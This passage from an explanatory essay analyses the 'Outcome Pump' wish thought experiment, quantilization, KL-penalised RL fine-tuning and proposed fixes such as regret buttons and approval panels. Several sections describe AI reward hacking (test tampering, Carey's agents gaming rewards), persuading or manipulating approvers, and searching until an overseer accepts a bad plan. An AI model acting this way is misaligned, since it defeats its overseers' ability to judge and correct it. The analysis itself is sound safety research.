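With q at 1 in 100, the bad measure works well. The explosion still ranks first, but it is so rare in the base distribution that rescues fill almost all of the top 1%. This works because q matches the rate of rescues in the example, which is exactly 1 in 100. A user who didn't know that rate might pick 1 in 10 and mostly leave her inside, or pick 1 in 1,000,000 and get the gas main explosion every time. If no crew is in reach, a q of 1 in 100 leaves her inside about 90% of the time and gives her a 10% chance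 of a fatal fall. The quantilizer then fails to help her, but an explosion remains very unlikely.

Taylor also proved that quantilizing gets the best expected score of any strategy that limits costs in this sense. If no action's probability may exceed 1/q times its base probability, the expected score is highest when the top-scoring actions get as much probability as allowed and the rest get none.

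MIRI also considers an old objection to AI systems that aim for "good enough" instead of "best", which is that they could often succeed by building a ruthless maximizer and handing it the job. A quantilizer would seldom do this if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. MIRI acknowledges that this protection depends on the base distribution. It adds that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value, and when they have to make many decisions.

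The last weakness follows from the same arithmetic, because the limits on separate decisions multiply. With q at 1/8, two separate decisions can make a harmful pair of actions 64 times more likely, while a single choice among pairs could make it only 8 times more likely. With q at 0.1, ten decisions can make a harmful sequence ten billion times more likely. Suppose a program buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution gives each an even chance. No single trade can become more than twice as likely. But if another computer records a million trades as ones and zeros and runs the result as software, the trades could spell out a malicious program that random trading would practically never produce.

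Getting a base distribution is also a problem. If engineers train a model to predict what a human would do, a very good model may predict one action with near certainty, and then the top 1% of the distribution is that same action. As with the empty street, what looked like a spread of possibilities was mostly ignorance about which one would happen.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks when quantilization's guarantee holds and then tests the method. He splits what a designer wants into an explicit reward, which the system receives, and an implicit reward, which covers whatever the designer left out. Human demonstrations have to supply the implicit reward. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the implicit reward has an upper limit, so that the main danger is that the explicit reward overrates an action. If the implicit reward has a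 lower limit but no upper limit, either plain imitation or plain optimization has a better guarantee. If it has neither limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

Carey's tests used three simulated tasks in which the stated reward was slightly wrong. A car was meant to reach a finishing line but was rewarded for being far to the right. A one-legged robot was meant to hop along but was rewarded for leaning forward. In video pinball, the reward was the real score, but the designer didn't want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers and nudge the table forever. Systems that simply maximized the stated reward gamed it in all three cases: the car sat on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball.

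The quantilizers beat these maximizers on every task. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 did substantially better in the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. Pinball was the only task where the theory offered any guarantee, yet the method worked best in hopping. Carey suggests that training errors may have hurt performance, since his quantilizers had only samples of human play and only approximated the distribution they were supposed to draw from. The results are encouraging evidence that quantilizers can avoid disasters, but they give only weak support for the idea that quantilizers can outperform the people in the demonstrations.

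### Training with a penalty for drift

The reweighting rule also describes a common way of training language models. A model starts with a probability for every possible response to a request, learned mostly from human writing. Engineers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scorer gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. To stop the model from drifting too far, they can subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a constant, β, times the relative entropy between the new model and the starting model, usually called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence in machine learning.

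Write P(x) for the starting model's probability of a response x, Q(x) for the new model's, and r(x) for the reward. The training tries to make this as large as possible:

average over Q of [r(x) − β log(Q(x) ÷ P(x))]

To see which Q is best, define a third distribution, Q*, in which the probability of x is proportional to P(x) × exp(r(x)/β). Let Z be the sum that rescales these weights to a total of one. Substituting Q* into the expression turns it into β log Z minus β times the relative entropy between Q and Q*. The first term doesn't depend on Q, and relative entropy is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. So the best possible model is Q* itself:

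new probability of x = P(x) × exp(r(x)/β) ÷ Z

Korbak and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that this has the form of a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. It also has the form of the Outcome Pump's rule. The factor exp(r/β) corresponds to the probability that the device keeps a run, and only its ratios matter. The distance wish is an example, with the mother's distance in metres as the reward and β at about 4.3 metres. A system trained to the optimum on that reward would choose the explosion 99.98% of the time, even with the penalty.

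So the penalty does not rule anything out. It makes improbable outcomes harder to select, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. The penalty's strength depends on β, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, part of a textbook on training models with human feedback, gives a current example. The open-source training code open-instruct uses a fixed β of 0.05. Suppose a response scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. At the optimum, the odds of success are multiplied by exp(20), or about 485 million. That is about 29 bits of selection, more than enough to make a one-in-a-million explosion nearly certain if nothing else scored. Real training runs stop well short of the optimum, and engineers often rescale rewards, so this calculation shows how much change the penalty would permit, not how far any actual model has moved.

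When a reward can only be 1 or 0, a spectacular success earns no more than an ordinary one. This is reassuring, because two responses that both succeed keep their original odds relative to each other, just as two histories with the same reset probability do. In this respect, the reward is more like the plain wish than the distance wish.

### How much the penalty still restrains

*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a LessWrong post from May 2025, starts from the burning building. Its author wondered why absurd solutions like the explosion seemed common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s but uncommon in later language models. The explanation might be scale, training on human writing, or the formulas used in modern reinforcement learning.

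The post traces a trend in the formulas from 1992 to 2024. Early methods raised the probability of whatever had earned a reward. From 2001, researchers began to measure the size of an update by how much it changed the probabilities of actions, and by 2015 they were explicitly limiting that change. A method from 2024 adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. The post argues that if training has taught a model that leading grandma out through the front door is good and leaving her inside is bad, the model will generally not blow up the building, even for a high expected reward, unless similar tricks have worked for it before.

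The author calls these takeaways uninformed and offers no measurements. The list also mixes two kinds of limit. A cap on each update limits only how far the model moves from its previous version, so small changes can add up. If each update could raise the probability of some response by up to a fifth, 76 updates could raise it a millionfold. Only a penalty tied to a fixed reference model restrains the total change.

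The author sees another gap in these methods: they limit changes in the probabilities of *actions*, while the concern is outcomes. A reply under the post argues that the penalty works mostly from sentence to sentence, where it keeps the text from turning into gibberish, and does little to restrain long-term plans. According to the reply, a model can still engage in blatant *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward in a way the designers didn't want. It would write long, beautiful paragraphs that lead naturally to the conclusion that it should reward hack.

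Some arithmetic supports the reply. Suppose a response is a thousand tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and one token determines whether the model solves the problem or tampers with the test. If training raises the probability of tampering at that token from one in a million to nearly 1 and changes nothing else, the relative entropy rises by about 13.8 in natural-log units. Averaged over the response, that is 0.014 per token, which looks like hardly any drift. With β at 0.05, the penalty for the whole change is 0.69, less than the reward of 1 for passing the test.

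Changes in actual models are this uneven. Comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning on checkable problems find almost no difference in the probabilities at most positions in a text, and large differences at a few, which account for a disproportionate share of the improvement. A small average drift can therefore accompany a large change in what the model ends up doing. The studies looked at reasoning performance, not tampering, so they don't show that penalties let bad plans through.

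Engineers have also changed how they use the penalty. RLHF Book describes a controller from 2019 that adjusted β during training. It raised β when the measured drift was above a target and lowered β when the drift was below it, with a cap on each adjustment. The target in effect set how much drift training could produce, or how many bits of selection it could apply. A fixed β, as in open-instruct, sets only the penalty per unit of drift, so the total drift depends on the available rewards. The book notes that one widely used training library dropped its version of the adaptive controller in a rewrite.

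Much of the restraint may come from reinforcement learning itself rather than from the penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to copy example answers. Both methods reached similar performance on a new task, but the models trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier knowledge. Models forgot more the further they drifted from the starting model, as measured on the new task. The task could be solved in many ways, and reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close to the starting model.

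This kind of training shares a mechanism with the Outcome Pump. The model learns from its own responses, so training can only reweight what it already produces. A response with zero probability never appears, so it can't be rewarded. Copying examples doesn't have this limit, because the examples can come from anywhere. Shenfeld and colleagues call the bias implicit, meaning that it comes from how the method samples and would exist without an explicit penalty. The bias is only a tendency, because enough training can build up behaviour that was very rare at the start, as each success makes the next more likely.

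*RL's Razor* measured forgetting, not whether a model achieves its goal by harmful means. How well staying close to the starting model prevents harm depends on how likely that model is to do the task acceptably. Suppose a model passes a programming test honestly in 1 attempt in 100 and by tampering with it in 1 in 1,000,000. Under the formula with β at 0.05, tampering ends up at about 1 in 10,000. If the test is so hard that the model passes honestly only once in 10 million attempts, and its starting chance of tampering is unchanged, tampering rises to about 91%. However, training might need to sample a million attempts before tampering occurred even once.

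## Attempts to repair the wish

The obvious repair after the explosion is to forbid explosions. In Yudkowsky's story, the user tries this by assigning a reset probability of almost 1 to any outcome that spreads the building's materials over too much space. The mother then falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

A clause like this, which rules out one bad way of granting a wish, is a *patch*. Yudkowsky drafts a wish in the style of the Open-Source Wish Project that contains several more. In it, the mother must get outside the boundaries of the burning building, but not through an explosion, not because the walls crumble and the building no longer has boundaries, and not because everyone waits until the fire is out and a rescue worker then removes her body.

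The user needs that last clause more than the others, even though it reads like a joke. Without a time limit, a wish that she be out of the building comes true in nearly every run without any help, because even if she dies, somebody eventually removes her body. The device would therefore usually keep the first run. The wish needs a deadline, though a longer one than the commenter's five seconds.

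### Forbidding the bad routes

A patch leaves the relative odds of the remaining outcomes unchanged. Ruling out the explosion makes the window fall more likely, but it makes the rescue more likely by the same factor. A patch that rules out only bad outcomes therefore always makes a good one more likely. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay defended wishing on roughly these grounds. They hoped they would use the device if they had no other way to get their mother out, and said that removing even some of the bad outcomes might be an improvement.

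The number of patches the user needs depends on the wish being patched. Under the distance wish, a single patch forbidding the explosion seems to succeed. With the invented odds used earlier, the mother is then rescued about half the time, remains inside about half the time, and falls from the window in only 1 case in 200.

Those odds cover only four endings. Under the distance wish, the device keeps an event that carries her 100 metres a hundred million times as readily as a rescue that leaves her at 20. Any such event with a base chance of one in ten billion is therefore as likely as the rescue. The user would have to think of every such event at least that probable while the house burns. Under the plain wish that she be outside, only the base chances count, so an event the user forgot has to be nearly as common as a rescue by the fire crew to matter much. A handful of patches might be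 enough for that wish.

The patch also has to be strong enough. A reset probability of 99.99% for explosions would be too low, because under the distance wish the device already rewinds 99.999999% of rescues. Even with the patch, an explosion would still happen about a third of the time.

Yudkowsky expects the list of patches to grow until it includes a judgment of every path through time. This fairly describes the distance wish, but not a mild wish made on a street with a fire station.

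### Saying what should be true

It seems better to ask for what the user wants than to list what they don't. Including "alive" in the wish replaces many separate patches, because it excludes the explosion, the broken neck, the body carried out of the ashes, and other deaths that nobody has thought of.

Yudkowsky agrees that the user wants this, and adds that the user also wants her healthy, so a rescue that leaves her with terrible burns is worse than one that doesn't. Her state of mind matters too. He imagines a giant purple monster roaring up out of nowhere and seizing her, which is worse than a fireman leading her out by a route that isn't burning, but much better than leaving her in the fire. He also imagines a wormhole dropping her on a desert island, alive and well but cut off from everyone she knows.

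Some of these additions matter much more than others. Without "alive", the wish can easily be granted in a way that kills her, but leaving out "not on a desert island" changes almost nothing, because she is far more likely to leave a burning building by ladder than through a wormhole. The most important conditions rule out common bad outcomes, and there may not be many of them.

The device relies on scanners, so the user must define "alive" as something they can detect, such as breathing or a heartbeat, at a particular time. A woman falling from a second-storey window is alive and outside the building for most of a second. If the device checks during that second, a fatal fall would satisfy the wish. The user should therefore ask that she be alive tomorrow or next month, since a later check rules out more slow deaths from smoke and burns.

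The other difficulty is asking for too much. A commenter suggested wishing for a rescue by a fireman in which nobody dies or suffers damage to more than 2% of their skin, bones or internal organs. The same commenter noted that things become murky when no outcome meets all the criteria. A strict wish can also go wrong when a few outcomes do meet them. If nearly every real rescue from this fire would leave her with more lung damage from smoke than the limit allows, the device rewinds those rescues too, even though they would have been good results, and the few outcomes that remain may be very odd.

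The user could avoid the strict limit by grading outcomes, with a perfect rescue at the top and an injured survivor somewhat lower. But the user would again have to decide how steeply the grades should fall, which is what went wrong when outcomes were graded by distance.

### The Emergency Regret Button

The Outcome Pump has a safety feature called the Emergency Regret Button. Every future function automatically assigns a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which the user presses it. In the story, the user can't remember ever pressing the button, but this should not reassure anyone, because a reset would also erase the memory of pressing it.

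In Yudkowsky's story, a beam hits the user before they can press the button, and the device's selection rule explains why. Suppose the user would press the button after 999 of every 1,000 disasters, and would be dead, unconscious or unable to reach it after the other one. The device can then freely keep only the disasters in which the user can't press the button. If a beam hits the user after one gas explosion in 1,000, it hits them after practically every explosion that the device keeps.

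The button still helps. It rewinds 999 disasters in 1,000, making disasters a thousand times less likely relative to rescues. Under the plain wish, with a crew in reach, this cuts the chance of a fatal fall from 9% to about 0.01%. Under the distance wish, it isn't enough. The explosion was about ten thousand times likelier than the rescue, so after a thousandfold cut it is still ten times likelier, and now the user dies as well.

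The button should reduce whatever chance a run already had of being kept, instead of setting the reset probability to a fixed figure. If pressing it set that probability to 99.9999%, the device would keep one regretted run in a million. Under the distance wish, it keeps only one ordinary rescue in a hundred million, so it would be more likely to keep a rescue that the user regrets than one that the user is happy with.

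### A password for satisfied users

With the regret button, an outcome stands unless someone presses the button. Two people independently proposed reversing this default, so that an outcome is rejected unless someone accepts it. In a LessWrong thread, quinesie described an "Outcome Pump 2.0", which resets time whenever a set period passes without somebody pressing a button marked "Accept Outcome". A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay proposed removing every function except the regret button, leaving that button on by default, and making it hard to turn off, perhaps with a lengthy password, so that only a satisfied user is at all likely to do so.

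The beam now achieves nothing, since a dead user can't accept. A reply to quinesie asked what happens if the event that kills the user also destroys the device. The answer in the thread was that it depends on how the time machine works. If time resets unless a message arrives from the future, a destroyed device sends no message, so the reset happens. If the device has to trigger the reset itself, a destroyed device can't do so, and the user stays dead.

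Commenters in the thread soon noticed that the design produces a world in which the button goes down, which need not be a good world. A building could collapse on the user, for example, and a brick could land on the button. If acceptance is a stored value in a computer, a cosmic ray could flip it.

Falling bricks will not type the right twenty-letter password, since there are about 2 × 10^28 possible strings. But a longer password protects only the keyboard. A circuit behind it compares the typed password with the stored one and sends an "accepted" signal, and a fault in that circuit is far more likely than one in 10^28. Making the password longer stops helping once another part is more likely to produce a false acceptance.

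The user is one of those parts. The commenter who proposed the password conceded that the user's brain might spontaneously rewire itself to hate their mother, but thought this much less likely than a proper rescue, and was surely right. However, there are more ordinary ways for the user to be satisfied even though their mother has died. In the confusion, a neighbour might mistakenly say that the crew took her out at the back, and the relieved user would type the password. If that happens in one fire in 1,000, and a rescue happens in one in 100, such false reports account for about 9% of accepted runs. If no crew is in reach, they account for nearly all of them.

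The best protection against this is for the user to decide beforehand not to type anything until they have sat down and talked with her, which requires a long enough period before the reset. Another commenter proposed a written note, to be placed on the device within a year, saying that the outcome is good enough and giving its value in dollars. The writer had to be the same person by DNA and bodily continuity. Somebody replied that the genie would take over the user's body. Most of the false reports would come to light within a year. But a long period also gives people time to come to terms with a death, and by the eleventh month a bereaved user might honestly write that things have turned out well enough.

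One commenter suggested asking for any path that ends with the user saying "thanks genie, great job" without coercion. Another replied that defining coercion is a problem in itself. Forbidding the pump to affect the user's brain except through the senses would be a big first step, this commenter said, but would still allow a very powerful argument that the user doesn't really want their mother to live. A participant who disagreed doubted that such arguments exist, unless they are good ones, in which case the user might be right to listen. The commenter who had raised the possibility thought it more cautious to assume that such arguments might exist.

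If the device is mindless, the argument has to come from someone who happens to be there, and a stranger who can talk a person out of wanting their mother alive must be less likely to turn up than a fire engine. A planner that can compose arguments and test them is much more worrying. One reply to quinesie imagined an AI that turns everybody into idiots who are deliriously happy to press "Accept Outcome" as often as they can, a result that an Outcome Pump would produce only if almost everything else had failed.

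quinesie's defence was that the device has no motives. The chance that a flipped bit leads it to talk a human panel into something bad must be smaller than the chance that a flipped bit anywhere leads a panel to do something bad, and people ignore the second chance all the time. The inequality is true, as a reply granted. But it compares the wrong things. As with the device's own breakdowns, what matters is how likely the freak error is compared with a good outcome that somebody accepts.

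### Judgement outside its usual range

Comments under Yudkowsky's essay also raise a more general worry, that human judgement may become less reliable when something selects for its approval. One commenter pointed out that tasty food used to be more or less healthy, until manufacturers could search a much larger range of foods for tastiness. The urge to grab something scarce was also a useful guide until shops began printing "limited time offer" on signs. Similarly, the user's satisfaction is a good guide among the outcomes that fires usually have, but it may be a worse one among outcomes selected only because they satisfy the user.

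Even a user with perfect judgement can judge only what they know when they type the password. One commenter imagined a dam bursting a few hundred metres upriver. The water puts out the fire and carries the mother away from the building, possibly alive, then destroys a town ten miles downstream. She might be wrapped in a blanket, and the user might type the password, before the water reaches the town. Another participant answered that events that start small and end in catastrophe are very rare among events that start small. That is a good reply for a mild wish, because what happens downstream doesn't affect whether the device favours the dam or the fire crew.

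People often don't either. The commenter who hoped they would use the device had known some young merchants who wanted to revive their shopping district. Over several years they obtained better lighting, landscaping and a beautiful fountain. Then their landlords raised the rents and they had to move out. With the device, they would have typed the password when the fountain was unveiled. Delayed harms like this are a reason to be careful with any plan, and they count against the Outcome Pump only to the extent that the device makes them more common.

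### Asking for the plan first

If the granter described its plan beforehand, the user could object before any harm was done. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay argued that this works with any genie that is clueless but not malicious. If the plan is to explode the building and have the mother's dead body fly out, the user says no and the genie tries again. If the description leaves out what happens to her, the user asks. A genie that omitted exactly the details needed to hide the flaw would be malicious and only pretending to be clueless.

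The Outcome Pump cannot do any of this, because it makes no forecasts. So the proposal replaces it with something that predicts the results of its actions, describes them, and answers questions truthfully.

Critics in the thread wondered how much the user would understand. One said that people have almost no intuition for very improbable events, and that a superintelligence might use strategies no human could follow. The commenter answered that the user only has to understand the result. Even if the genie uses a method beyond all human physics to throw the mother out at a hundred miles an hour, the user can still object to her being thrown out that fast. No amount of questioning will reveal every consequence, but people's own actions carry the same risk. A genie carrying out the rescue, or a person, might open a door that would have stopped an assassin's bullet aimed at the mayor ten years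 later if it had been left closed.

The commenter compared this interview with the Turing test, in which a judge decides by conversation whether they are talking to a person. In both, people do better by asking questions as they go than by writing a complete list in advance. This is the strongest point in favour of the proposal. Each answer suggests the next question, and somebody who would never have thought of forbidding an explosion will object as soon as they hear of one. A critic replied that some plans may change society in subtle, sweeping ways that nobody can explain, because the builder made the genie to grant wishes, not to explain them. There may also be no time for an interview during a fire.

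The division into clueless and malicious genies leaves out a granter that revises its plan until the user says yes. In quinesie's version for AI, the system simulates the world, reports the projected outcome to a human, and recalculates if the human rejects it. quinesie expected it to fail harmlessly, by submitting "utterly inane proposals" until somebody gave it better instructions or turned it off. Its advantage over the time machine is that reviewers know when they have rejected ten thousand proposals and can give up, whereas the user of an Outcome Pump remembers no rejections.

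But the panel also makes mistakes, and they accumulate over a long search. Suppose it accepts every good proposal and one in 1,000 bad ones. About 9% of the accepted proposals are bad if one proposal in 100 is good, but about 99% are bad if only one in 100,000 is good. This happens even if nobody lies to the panel, because the search selects the bad proposals that the panel is worst at judging.

### "Interpret my wishes how I interpret them"

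One of the earliest commenters on Yudkowsky's essay proposed asking the genie to interpret the wisher's wishes as the wisher does. The commenter asked whether anyone could find a problem with this, and quite a few people did.

The Outcome Pump cannot take such a wish as input. The user would need a future function that favours the outcomes they intended, and writing one was the original problem. Another commenter wanted a genie that understands a programming language, so that they could instruct it without ambiguity. The user already had something close to that, since distance from the centre of the building is unambiguous and the device applied it without error.

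A genie that understands English can at least receive the wish, but it has to interpret that sentence too. If it consistently misreads people in some way, it will also misread the request to stop misreading them. Someone in the thread gave a software example, in which a program told to do what its user means might run a procedure called doWhatYouMean() that doesn't do what the user means. So the wish helps only if the granter's makers have already built it to act on intent, which is most of what the wish was meant to achieve. It could still be worth saying to a granter that can read requests either strictly or generously, as people say "use your judgement" to a new assistant.

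Such a granter needs a model of the person. Commenters doubted that there is always something definite to model. People have a dozen conflicting impulses, and how they would interpret a wish may depend on how they slept, what they had for lunch, and the order in which they are asked questions. Large parts of the interpretation may not exist until somebody asks for it.

One reply deals with most of this, namely that the hard questions tend to be the ones where a mistake does little harm. Suppose a person asks for a long life, and the genie must choose between 200 years with a 20% chance of a painful death and 201 years with a 21% chance. The genie may well choose wrongly, but the person will hardly care. The person would strongly object to being made immortal by being turned into a fungal colony, but any genie with a decent model of people would easily know that.

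A user's intentions aren't always clear, even to the user. Yudkowsky asks whether the rescue is still worthwhile if a beam has crushed the mother's body and left only her head, with a cryonics team outside ready to freeze it. Many people could not say what they would want, though the answer matters a great deal. A granter that reads intent well would still have to do something, and asking the user might be the best it could do.

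Agreement between the wisher and the genie could also come from changing the wisher. One commenter wished for a genie that shares all of their judgment criteria. Another replied that any genie would do once the wisher's criteria had been altered to match, and a third thought it most efficient to kill the wisher and supply an inanimate object. The wish should therefore refer to the wisher's interpretation at the moment of wishing. This prevents the trick but doesn't settle what the genie should do about matters the wisher doesn't understand. A commenter asked whether the genie should then consult a version of the wisher who does understand, and what should happen if several such versions disagree.

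### Rules and judges

Another commenter pointed out that first-year law students learn that every clear rule has situations where it doesn't apply or gives a bad result, which is why judges need some discretion. Patches and positive conditions are like rules, because they change the content of the wish before anything happens. The regret button, the password and the interview specify little in the wish itself and add a person's judgement afterwards, or at least once there is a plan to look at.

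In the arithmetic, a scanner that checks for life and a user with a regret button do the same job. Each stops most of the bad outcomes and misses a few. If a check misses one disaster in 1,000 and lets every rescue through, it multiplies the odds of a rescue by 1,000. Whether this is enough depends on the odds before, as the invented fire shows:

| Chance of a rescue | Plain wish, crew in reach | Plain wish, no crew in reach | Distance wish, crew in reach |
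|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 91% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Explosion forbidden | 91% | 0.01% | 50% |
| A check that misses 1 disaster in 1,000 | 99.99% | 9% | 9% |

Two checks may well fail together, because an explosion that wrecks the scanner is also likely to hit the user. If they failed independently, they would multiply the odds by a million.

Most of these repairs leave a risk whose size depends on how hard the device has to select. Only "as I mean it" fails whatever the odds, and only if the device cannot take in the user's meaning. The regret button comes close to failing in principle too, because it misses disasters that stop the user from pressing it, and a strong enough wish will lead to them. Reversing the default removes that flaw and leaves the smaller ones of mistaken, pressured or hasty approval. The content of the wish and the user's judgement also compensate for each other's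 gaps. A wish that she be alive and outside makes good outcomes common among the runs that reach the user, who can then catch problems the scanners can't detect.

Judges are a safeguard partly because the losing side can't rerun the trial until it wins. If it could, it would eventually win even a weak case through one of the judge's rare mistakes. A reply to quinesie mentions an older proposal by Yudkowsky, from a 2004 document since marked obsolete, that avoids this problem. At first, the only goal of an AI designed to be friendly would be to work out what such an AI should do. A "Last Judge" would then read its report and decide whether to let it go ahead. The AI produces the report by trying to answer the question, not by searching for something the judge will approve, so the judge's mistakes stay rare. This holds only if a refusal is final. If the AI responds to each refusal by drafting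 another report, it can continue until the judge approves one by mistake, which is the same problem an "Accept Outcome" button has.

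## Unstated constraints in ordinary requests

The seven-word request "Get my mother out of the building" leaves out most of what the user wants. The missing conditions vary in complexity, which patching them one at a time ignores. Some need only a single line in the future function, while others require a value for everything that might be lost in the rescue.

### Exclusions, grades and prices

The user is trying to save their mother, so the wish must exclude any outcome in which she dies, however well the rest goes. To do this, the future function only needs to detect her death and assign it a reset probability of 1.

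Burns, terror and exile vary in severity, and Yudkowsky ranks them between the mother's death and a rescue that leaves her unharmed. A ranking is enough for a person choosing between two outcomes, but the Outcome Pump needs numbers. Suppose that one fire in 1,000 would end with the mother rescued unhurt, and one in 100 with her rescued but burned. If the device keeps every unhurt rescue and half of the burned ones, she has burns about 83% of the time. If it keeps every unhurt rescue but only one burned rescue in 1,000, she has burns about 1% of the time. Both settings fit the ranking. But the strict one keeps far fewer runs, so it can make a freak disaster up to about 990 times as likely, compared with about 170 times for the other. The user has to decide how much of that risk is worth taking to spare her the burns.

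Yudkowsky then considers what else might be lost in the rescue. He thinks it is clearly acceptable if a car kills the family dog on its way to alert a fireman, though it would be better if the dog lived. The user would not trade another person's life for the mother's, but Yudkowsky asks whether they would trade a convicted murderer's, or two murderers'. He also asks whether they would give up every copy of Bach's Little Fugue in G minor, including people's memories of it, and whether the answer changes if the mother has a terminal illness and would die in eighteen months anyway.

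These values depend on one another. The eighteen months change what a murderer's life or a fugue is worth in exchange, so the user can't value each item separately and add up the results. Some values also depend on things that a scanner could not find afterwards. Yudkowsky asks whether it matters that the murderer died trying to save the mother out of the goodness of his heart, even though the same people are alive and dead whatever his motive was.

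It also matters whose values the device uses. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) starts from the economist's problem of a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out, and points out that an AI system usually has several principals. Only one person enters a wish into the Outcome Pump, but the fire also concerns the mother, the neighbours, the crew and the murderer. A device that held all of the user's values would still value a stranger's life as the user does, and the stranger might object.

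A wish does not endanger something merely by leaving it out. Suppose the dog dies in one in 50 ordinary rescues. If the wish is only that the mother be outside, the rescues keep their relative odds, so the dog still dies in one in 50 of those the device keeps. The dog's death becomes more likely only if it tends to occur with something the wish makes more likely, for instance if the crew comes mainly when the dog runs into the road.

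### Why speakers don't notice

Yudkowsky's explanation, that terrible plans never occur to people, works well for outcomes the user would rule out entirely. It works less well for trade-offs, because nobody strongly rejects saving a mother even if a dog dies as a result. The user probably just hasn't thought about the dog yet.

Speakers also have a good reason to leave out conditions they have thought of. Someone picturing a gas explosion still wouldn't shout "but don't blow it up" to a firefighter, because the firefighter already knows that and the remark would waste time.

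The two explanations make different predictions about a speaker who knows that the listener is a machine. If people leave things out only to be brief, they should start listing them as soon as the listener might not know them. If people leave things out because the bad plans never come to mind, telling them to be careful won't help much. The user in the story knows that the device isn't sentient and is careful with the scanners, but still forgets to specify "alive". The story is fiction, but the mistake is believable. The Open-Source Wish Project tried to be as careful as possible, but its wish for immortality still reads more like a list of what its drafters thought of than a complete list.

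### Wade's beetles

*The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, which Yudkowsky's essay draws on, describes a real case in which biologists expected predators to restrain their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. But an animal that breeds freely usually leaves more descendants than its restrained neighbours, even if the group suffers. Selection between groups would have to be stronger than it usually is in nature to overcome this. In a laboratory, though, an experimenter can make it as strong as necessary by choosing which whole populations found new ones.

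In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, Wade (1976) selected among populations of flour beetles every 37 days, in some lines for more adults and in others for fewer. After nine rounds, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, the populations selected for more adults averaged 178 beetles and those selected for fewer averaged 20.

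Yudkowsky stresses the cannibalism, especially of immature females. Wade's own summary lists changes in fecundity, development time, body weight and cannibalism rates, and does not single out young females. He held these changes responsible for part of the difference in population size. A fall in fecundity, the number of offspring an animal can produce, would look rather like the restraint that the early biologists expected. If the beetles in the small populations laid fewer eggs, the theorists had predicted one of the ways to keep a population small and missed the others.

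Selection for small populations favours any heritable trait that keeps numbers down, cruel or not, including traits no biologist would have suggested. Similarly, the Outcome Pump favours any outcome that scores well and was likely enough to begin with.

### Dice, hamburgers and rowing boats

Philosophers had already written a good deal about what requests leave unsaid. In a note in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines that someone tells him to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the person says they didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the person must have thought of excluding dice when they gave the order. They need not have, and they can still truthfully say afterwards that they didn't mean dice.

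This matches Yudkowsky's account of what goes on in the speaker's head. It gives reason to think that speakers do not run through the exclusions first, but not that there are countless exclusions. It also casts some doubt on the idea that the order was defective, since most people who heard it would have taught the children something suitable.

In *Literal Meaning* (1978), John Searle imagines ordering a hamburger, medium rare, with ketchup and mustard, and getting it inside a cubic yard of solid plastic that takes a jackhammer to open. In another version, the hamburger is a mile wide. Searle thinks the restaurant has not fulfilled the order in either case, although the customer said exactly what he meant. He holds that a sentence determines what counts as fulfilling it only given background assumptions, in this case about food, restaurants and eating.

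If Searle is right that a sentence's literal meaning depends on background assumptions, the explosion doesn't grant even the literal request, because "get my mother out," said beside a fire, doesn't cover throwing her dead body into the air. This is a fair objection to blaming literalness for the outcome. But Searle's point would not have saved her, because the device received only a measure of distance, not a sentence.

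Searle holds that there are indefinitely many assumptions. He adds that any sentence spelling one out relies on further assumptions to be understood, so the customer can't state them all by writing a longer order. This is the closest claim in the older literature to Yudkowsky's claim about patches. But Searle concludes that people understand orders without such a list, mainly by knowing how to do things like eat in restaurants. A granter with the same know-how would not need the list either.

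In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Paul Grice tried to explain how listeners work out what a speaker means from what they say. He proposed that people in a conversation expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires, and to give as much information as is needed but no more. If a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner, the driver can infer that the passer-by thinks it may be open. Grice called such an unstated message an implicature. He thought the same expectations apply outside conversation. For example, somebody who needs four screws while mending a car expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

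"Alive" may not be an implicature in Grice's strict sense, since the user isn't hinting at it, but his rule against giving more information than needed still explains why nobody says it. Grice also allowed that the list of things a remark might convey is sometimes open-ended, though the listener works them out from a few principles and what both people know. This suggests that a granter may not need a separate instruction for each of the countless constraints, just as the single rule "divisible by two" picks out infinitely many numbers.

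John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, described this problem for machines in *Circumscription* (1980). He discusses a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. He imagines giving it to someone who suggests walking to a bridge. When told there is no bridge, this person proposes a helicopter. When shown the proper solution, they object that the boat might leak or have no oars, and then that a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*. A full statement of the conditions under which an action succeeds would need an impractical number of qualifications, and someone could always think of another.

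So the list of things that could stop the boat, such as leaks and monsters, has no natural end. McCarthy replaced the list with one rule of default reasoning, under which a program assumes that nothing prevents the boat from crossing unless the facts it has imply otherwise.

His qualifications concern whether a plan will work, while the user's concern whether its result is welcome. Even so, the default rule would offer some protection in the case of the fire, because a planner that assumed nothing out of the ordinary would overlook the option of setting off the gas main, as the user did. The Outcome Pump cannot have this protection because it tries whatever physics allows.

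### Peas and vases

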